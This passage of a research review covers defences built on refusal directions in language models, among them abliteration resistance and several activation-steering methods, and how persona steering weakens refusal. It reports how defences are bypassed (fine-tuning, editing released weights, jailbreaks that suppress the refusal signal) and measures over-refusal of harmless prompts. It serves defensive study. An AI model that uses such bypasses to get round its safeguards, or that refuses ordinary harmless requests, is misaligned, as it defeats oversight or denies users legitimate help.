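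Probably the most important gap in Brugere and colleagues' tests of INSEP is an attacker who uses gradient descent to find a new direction in the defended model. Wollschläger and colleagues used this kind of search on ordinary models. It doesn't need harmful and harmless prompts to produce different average activations, so it could succeed where the difference in means finds nothing.

The researchers estimated the direction again after applying the defence, for both longer refusals and refusal aliases, but they used the standard procedure without adapting it. None of these studies tested GOSV. INSEP and the decoys might not stop it, because both mainly target the estimate of a direction. Head-level dropout may have the best chance of stopping GOSV, since it makes the model less dependent on particular heads, but GOSV can replace hundreds of heads at once.

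On this evidence, a developer can make an open-weight model resist the quick edits used to produce most abliterated copies, but the model will over-refuse more and sometimes lose a few points of general knowledge. That is worth doing if most people who want an unrestricted model won't go to much trouble to get one. It won't stop someone who fine-tunes the model. In Brugere and colleagues' fine-tuning test, INSEP lowered harm only from 0.727 to 0.717, and even Booster, which was designed to resist fine-tuning, gave no protection.

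A developer also has to apply the defence before the first release. As Truong points out, an attacker who has the original weights can edit those instead of the defended version. The original weights of every model in these experiments are already public, so the defences can only help models that haven't been released yet.

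## Using safety directions to protect a running model

A company that serves a model from its own computers can read and change the model's activations on every request, while attackers can only send it text. One defence is to add the refusal direction to these activations, which should restore a refusal signal that a jailbreak has weakened. Researchers have tested many versions of this defence, all on open-weight models, so their results don't show what companies do with the systems they serve.

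### The cost of steering every request

Steering every request toward refusal also blocks harmless ones. For example, adding the refusal direction made Gemma 7B decline a question about yoga. Weaker steering doesn't solve this, because it doesn't change which prompts are closer to refusal. If a harmless prompt starts closer to refusal than a disguised harmful one, steering strong enough to block the harmful prompt will also block the harmless one.

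Bosco and Srinivasan measured the side effects of steering in Falcon-Mamba, using a jailbreak that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. Steering every prompt cut attack success from 98.0% to 5.0%, but the model then refused 86.0% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, up from 12.0%. They then added a detector, a linear classifier run on the activations once per prompt, and steered only the prompts it flagged. Attack success stayed at 5.0%, and the refusal rate on the harmless prompts returned to 12.0%.

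That second result makes the method look better than it is, because the team had trained the detector on the same kind of harmless prompts. On a harder, unfamiliar set of harmless prompts, the model refused 46.3%. Sending a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fired protected the model about as well as steering did, with 47.5% over-refusal on the same set, so the selectivity came from the detector.

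### Steering when a condition is met

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, proposed a method called conditional activation steering, or CAST. It uses a behaviour vector v, which causes refusal, and a condition vector c, which represents the kind of prompt to refuse. To find c for harmful prompts in general, they contrasted 4,050 harmful prompts with everyday instructions. CAST then compares each activation h with its own projection onto c:

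s = cosine similarity(h, projection of h onto c)

h′ = h + αv if s > θ, and h otherwise

Suppose c is (1, 0) and the threshold θ is 0.5. An activation of (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, so CAST steers. An activation of (1, 4) has a similarity of only 0.24, so CAST doesn't steer. An activation of (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because its projection is (−3, 0), which points the same way along c's line as the activation does. The score measures how much of the activation lies along that line, regardless of direction.

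A search over the model's layers finds the best layer and threshold, and whether steering applies above or below it. Once the condition is met, CAST steers every later token. An operator can also combine conditions, so that the model refuses both hate speech and adult content, for example, or reverse one, so that it refuses everything except legal questions.

The weak point is the threshold. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTSTEER* that with the threshold chosen for Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger also fired on many mathematics questions. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that when CAST was used against toxic language, the trigger often didn't fire, especially in Gemma 2 2B. Toxicity therefore fell only a little, though Gemma kept its abilities.

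### Scaling the strength to the input

AdaSteer varies the strength of steering instead of turning it on or off. According to Kwon and colleagues, it sets the strength for each input using two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In principle, it steers strongly on clearly harmful requests and little or not at all on harmless ones.

Kwon and colleagues tested both methods on the same two models, along with SafeSwitch, which turns on refusal when a trained probe predicts an unsafe answer. They took harmful requests without jailbreaks from JailbreakBench and harmless ones from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe. They used GSM8K to test school mathematics.

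| Model | Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 93.0% | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 100.0% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdaSteer | 96.0% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeSwitch | 100.0% | 78.8% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 95.0% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAST | 100.0% | 93.2% | 1.1% |
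| Qwen2.5-7B | AdaSteer | 71.0% | 90.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeSwitch | 100.0% | 74.4% | 82.1% |

CAST made both models almost useless for mathematics, although the share of XSTest prompts they answered fell by only a few points. A defence can therefore do well on an over-refusal test and still ruin ordinary use. AdaSteer worked reasonably well on Llama, but on Qwen it reduced refusals of harmful requests and caused the mathematics score to collapse.

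A rival team ran these tests, so better settings might improve the results. But Bosco and Srinivasan also got poor results with CAST. Even when they gave it their own detector, it left only 9.5% of Falcon-Mamba's answers to harmful prompts coherent.

### Leaving harmless activations untouched

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the push from the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

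Δ is a matrix. It should turn harmless activations into roughly zero and harmful ones into the refusal direction r. To get the first property, the team uses the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of all directions perpendicular to every one of them. The method has three steps:

1. Collect activations from many harmless prompts and find their null space.
2. Build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation lying in that space. P turns every collected harmless activation into zero.
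3. Use least squares to fit a second matrix that turns the remaining part of harmful activations into r. Δ applies P first and then this matrix.

Suppose the harmless activations are (1, 0) and (2, 0). Their null space is the second axis, so P turns a harmful activation of (1, 2) into (0, 2) and the harmless ones into (0, 0). If r is (2, 0), a matrix that turns (x, y) into (y, 0) then gives the harmful prompt the full push of (2, 0) and the harmless ones none. The push can point along the axis that harmless activations occupy, because the constraint limits which activations trigger it, not its direction.

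The guarantee covers only the harmless prompts used in step 1. A new harmless prompt at (1, 1) would get a push of (1, 0). Real activations are also unlikely to leave any direction completely empty when there are far more prompts than dimensions. A practical version has to treat nearly empty directions as empty, so Sheng and colleagues promise a push that is nearly zero. They report that AlphaSteer beat other steering methods against several jailbreaks and largely preserved general abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaSteer on 12 models in *LLM-VA* and found that it preserved 94.50% of the original scores on six ordinary language and mathematics tasks.

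### A one-sided gate for images and video

Models that accept images usually get most of their safety training on text. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested whether a refusal direction found with text alone could protect these models. Steering along it made models refuse safe images too, because image activations were shifted towards refusal regardless of content. They corrected this by subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images, which have no meaning but still carry whatever is common to images.

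Their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), then applies a gate to the corrected activation h:

s = max(0, r̂·h) r̂

Let r̂ be (1, 0). A projection of 2 gives s = (2, 0), which pushes the model towards refusal. A projection of −1 gives max(0, −1) = 0, so s is (0, 0) and the activation doesn't change. Unlike CAST's similarity score, the gate distinguishes positive projections from negative ones.

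MARS then rescales s to a final push whose length is the distance from h to the nearer of two averages, one for text prompts the model accepted and one for those it refused. If that distance is 1.5, the projection of 2 gives a push of (1.5, 0), and so would a projection of 0.1. The projection therefore determines whether MARS steers but not how far, so even a safe image just over the threshold gets a full push.

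The table shows how often five models refused to caption images, before and after MARS. MMMU-Pro tests understanding and reasoning with images.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
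| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

These gains are large for a method that uses no harmful images. On a set of video jailbreaks, refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL. Qwen3.5 lost nearly a third of its MMMU-Pro score, a large drop that D'Incà and colleagues describe as modest over-refusal. They counted refusals by matching phrases, so the captioning figures can't be compared with attack success rates from a classifier.

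The correction for images matters much more than the gate. Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. Removing the gate hardly changed refusals in the three models tested and lowered MMMU-Pro scores by 0.5 to 1.9 points. This makes sense because an ungated negative projection pushes the model towards accepting a safe image, which it was already likely to do.

D'Incà and colleagues also compared MARS with SASA, which trains a classifier on harmful images and text and replaces unsafe answers with a fixed refusal. SASA detected 90.0% of unsafe images in Gemma 3 but refused 71.1% of safe ones. In Qwen3-VL, it detected only 20.1% of unsafe images. Steering sometimes beat a detector with a fixed refusal here, unlike in Falcon-Mamba, though the two methods don't share a detector.

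### Making willingness to answer depend on safety

The methods so far mainly add refusals, so they can't do much for a model that already refuses too often. Zhang and colleagues try to stop models both from refusing harmless prompts and from answering harmful ones, with one edit to the weights. At each layer of 12 models, they trained one linear classifier to separate harmless from harmful prompts and another to separate answered from refused ones. The resulting directions, v_b for harmless and v_a for answering, were nearly perpendicular. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and refusing are separate.

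LLM-VA changes a sublayer's output matrix so that an output y becomes

y′ = y + (k(v_b·y) − v_a·y) v_a

where k corrects for the different spreads of the two projections. The edit removes the output's component along v_a and puts the safety judgement in its place. Let v_a be (1, 0), v_b be (0, 1) and k be 1. An output of (2, −1.5) leans towards answering a request that the model reads as harmful. The edit turns it into (−1.5, −1.5), which leans towards refusing. An output of (−1, 2), from a harmless request that the model was about to refuse, becomes (2, 2).

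Editing one layer changes the inputs to later ones, so the team repeats the procedure up to 30 times. The edited model then needs no extra code to run.

The 12 models have 3 to 15 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues report average decreases of 18.50% in attack success and 22.00% in over-refusal (probably percentage points). The edit mostly reduced whichever error was more common at the start. Mistral-7B, which had answered 81% of harmful prompts, became safer, and Llama-3.1-8B, which had refused 53% of harmless prompts, became more helpful. The models kept 95.92% of their scores on ordinary tasks and 91.60% in mathematics.

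The main result, a rise in average F1 score from 0.56 to 0.77, is weaker than it looks. F1 combines the share of answered prompts that were harmless with the share of harmless prompts that were answered. AlphaSteer scored about 0.69, and a model that answered everything would score 0.67, because the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The test also used only 50 prompts from each of four datasets, chosen because the original models had handled them badly, so the error rates can't be compared with those from ordinary test sets. Results on five other datasets varied.

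If a jailbreak makes a request look safe to the model, the edit also makes the model more willing to answer it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't test it.

Fine-tuning guided by a model's internals can also make the model refuse more harmless prompts. Park and colleagues trained scaling factors for the attention heads behind one kind of jailbreak, fine-tuned the model to refuse with the scaling applied, and then removed it. On Llama-3.1-8B, that jailbreak's success rate fell from 42% to 8% with no loss on MMLU, but the refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 28.9% to 66.8%.

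### Reading two scores and adding a reminder

Sentinel monitors a model's activations without changing them. Weng and colleagues built it on their finding that attention mostly detects harm while later MLPs produce the refusal. It computes two scores. The first averages the output of harm classifiers on selected attention sublayers, and the second averages how strongly selected MLPs push towards refusal words. Some jailbreaks lowered both scores, while others left the first fairly high but kept the second low. Harmless prompts that the models refused tended to score higher on both than those they answered.

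Before the model starts its reply, a classifier uses the layer-by-layer values behind the two scores to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse. Sentinel then adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both, or nothing. For example, it adds the safety reminder when the model seems about to answer a harmful request.

The table gives averages over eight models.

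| Text added | Success of jailbreaks that had worked | Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts refused before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.97% | 0.00% | 88.73% |
| Safety reminder, always | 30.45% | 2.90% | 85.24% |
| Helpfulness reminder, always | 68.22% | 0.00% | 59.95% |
| Both, always | 45.73% | 0.13% | 76.70% |
| Sentinel | 35.17% | 0.13% | 55.72% |

Weng and colleagues chose jailbreaks that had already succeeded and harmless prompts that the models had already refused. These rates are therefore far higher than in ordinary tests and can't be compared with those of other methods. The selection also exaggerates every improvement. Even the helpfulness reminder cut jailbreak success by 28 points, presumably because almost any change to a prompt that barely worked can make it fail.

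The fair baseline for Sentinel is always adding both reminders, and Sentinel did better than that on jailbreaks and over-refusal. It also did better with both scores than with either one alone. With only the recognition score, the models refused 74.32% of the previously refused harmless prompts, and with only the refusal score, they refused 67.47%.

### From flat refusals to safe alternatives

Most of these defences are designed to make the model refuse, and the refusals are often short and formulaic. Kwon and colleagues' method, ALTSTEER, is meant to add an explanation and a safe alternative after the refusal, somewhat like the partial answers that OpenAI now trains its models to give.

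ALTSTEER uses a refusal vector and an alternative vector. To get the alternative vector, the researchers ask a model to refuse the same harmful requests in two styles, with and without an explanation and a suggestion, and take the difference between the average activations. They then remove any part that lies along the refusal vector. ALTSTEER steers only if the prompt's average cosine similarity with the refusal vector across all layers is above zero.

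The strengths change as the answer grows. At token i out of a maximum of T,

refusal strength = a(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b(1 + √(i/T))

where a and b are the starting strengths. A quarter of the way through, √(i/T) is 0.5, so the refusal push has halved and the alternative push has grown by half.

Across four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, and the share that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. The model's usefulness hardly changed. It scored 74.3% on GSM8K and still answered 93.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. Qwen2.5-7B already offered alternatives 89.8% of the time, and its share of safe alternatives fell from 84.3% to 83.1%.

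Longer answers also give harmful content more chances to appear. In Llama, 18.0% of the alternatives were unsafe, up from 8.6%. Alternatives had also become three times as common, so the share of all harmful requests that received an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to 13%. Steering with the alternative vector alone made 24.9% of the alternatives unsafe, so the refusal vector does help.

ALTSTEER is better seen as a way to improve refusals than as a defence against attacks. It barely changed Llama's refusal rates. Its gate also depends on the refusal signal, so a jailbreak that suppresses this signal would probably keep the steering off.

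### How other steering weakens refusal

Operators also steer models for purposes unrelated to refusal, such as giving them a personality. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) studied the side effects of vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They tested plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives average attack success, with the worst combination of behaviour and attack in brackets.

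| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Steering | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Steering, refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Steering, learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

These figures are for steering towards each behaviour. Steering away from the behaviours mostly lowered attack success in the Qwen models, but in Llama, steering towards or away from them could raise it. An operator therefore can't assume that a harmless-looking vector is safe in either direction.

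Removing the usual refusal direction from the steering vector helped only a little. Li and Kasneci instead learn which direction to remove. They change the steering vector v to v − r̂(r̂·v) and use gradient descent to find the r̂ that minimises

L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_refusal − ε₂)

L_safety is high if steering makes refusals of harmful prompts less likely. L_effect measures how far the new vector's effect departs from the original's, and L_refusal measures added refusals of harmless prompts. The εs are the limits allowed for these two side effects. Each λ rises while its limit is broken and falls once it is met, so nobody has to tune the weights by hand. (Li and Kasneci also named their method CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering.)

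The repaired vectors worked on three kinds of jailbreak that the team had not used in training. They kept on average 87.6% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level. Both limits were needed, since refusals of harmless prompts rose by about 50 points when the team dropped them for one vector in Llama.

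The repair works, but it doesn't establish Li and Kasneci's conclusion that the original vector contains a separable part that damages safety. Removing a direction from a vector can also add a new push. Suppose v is (2, 0) and the search picks r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The projection is 1.2, so the repaired vector is (2, 0) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96), which has a component along the second axis where the original had none. The search can select a direction whose removal adds a push towards refusal, which may be why attack success in both Qwen models fell below its level without steering.
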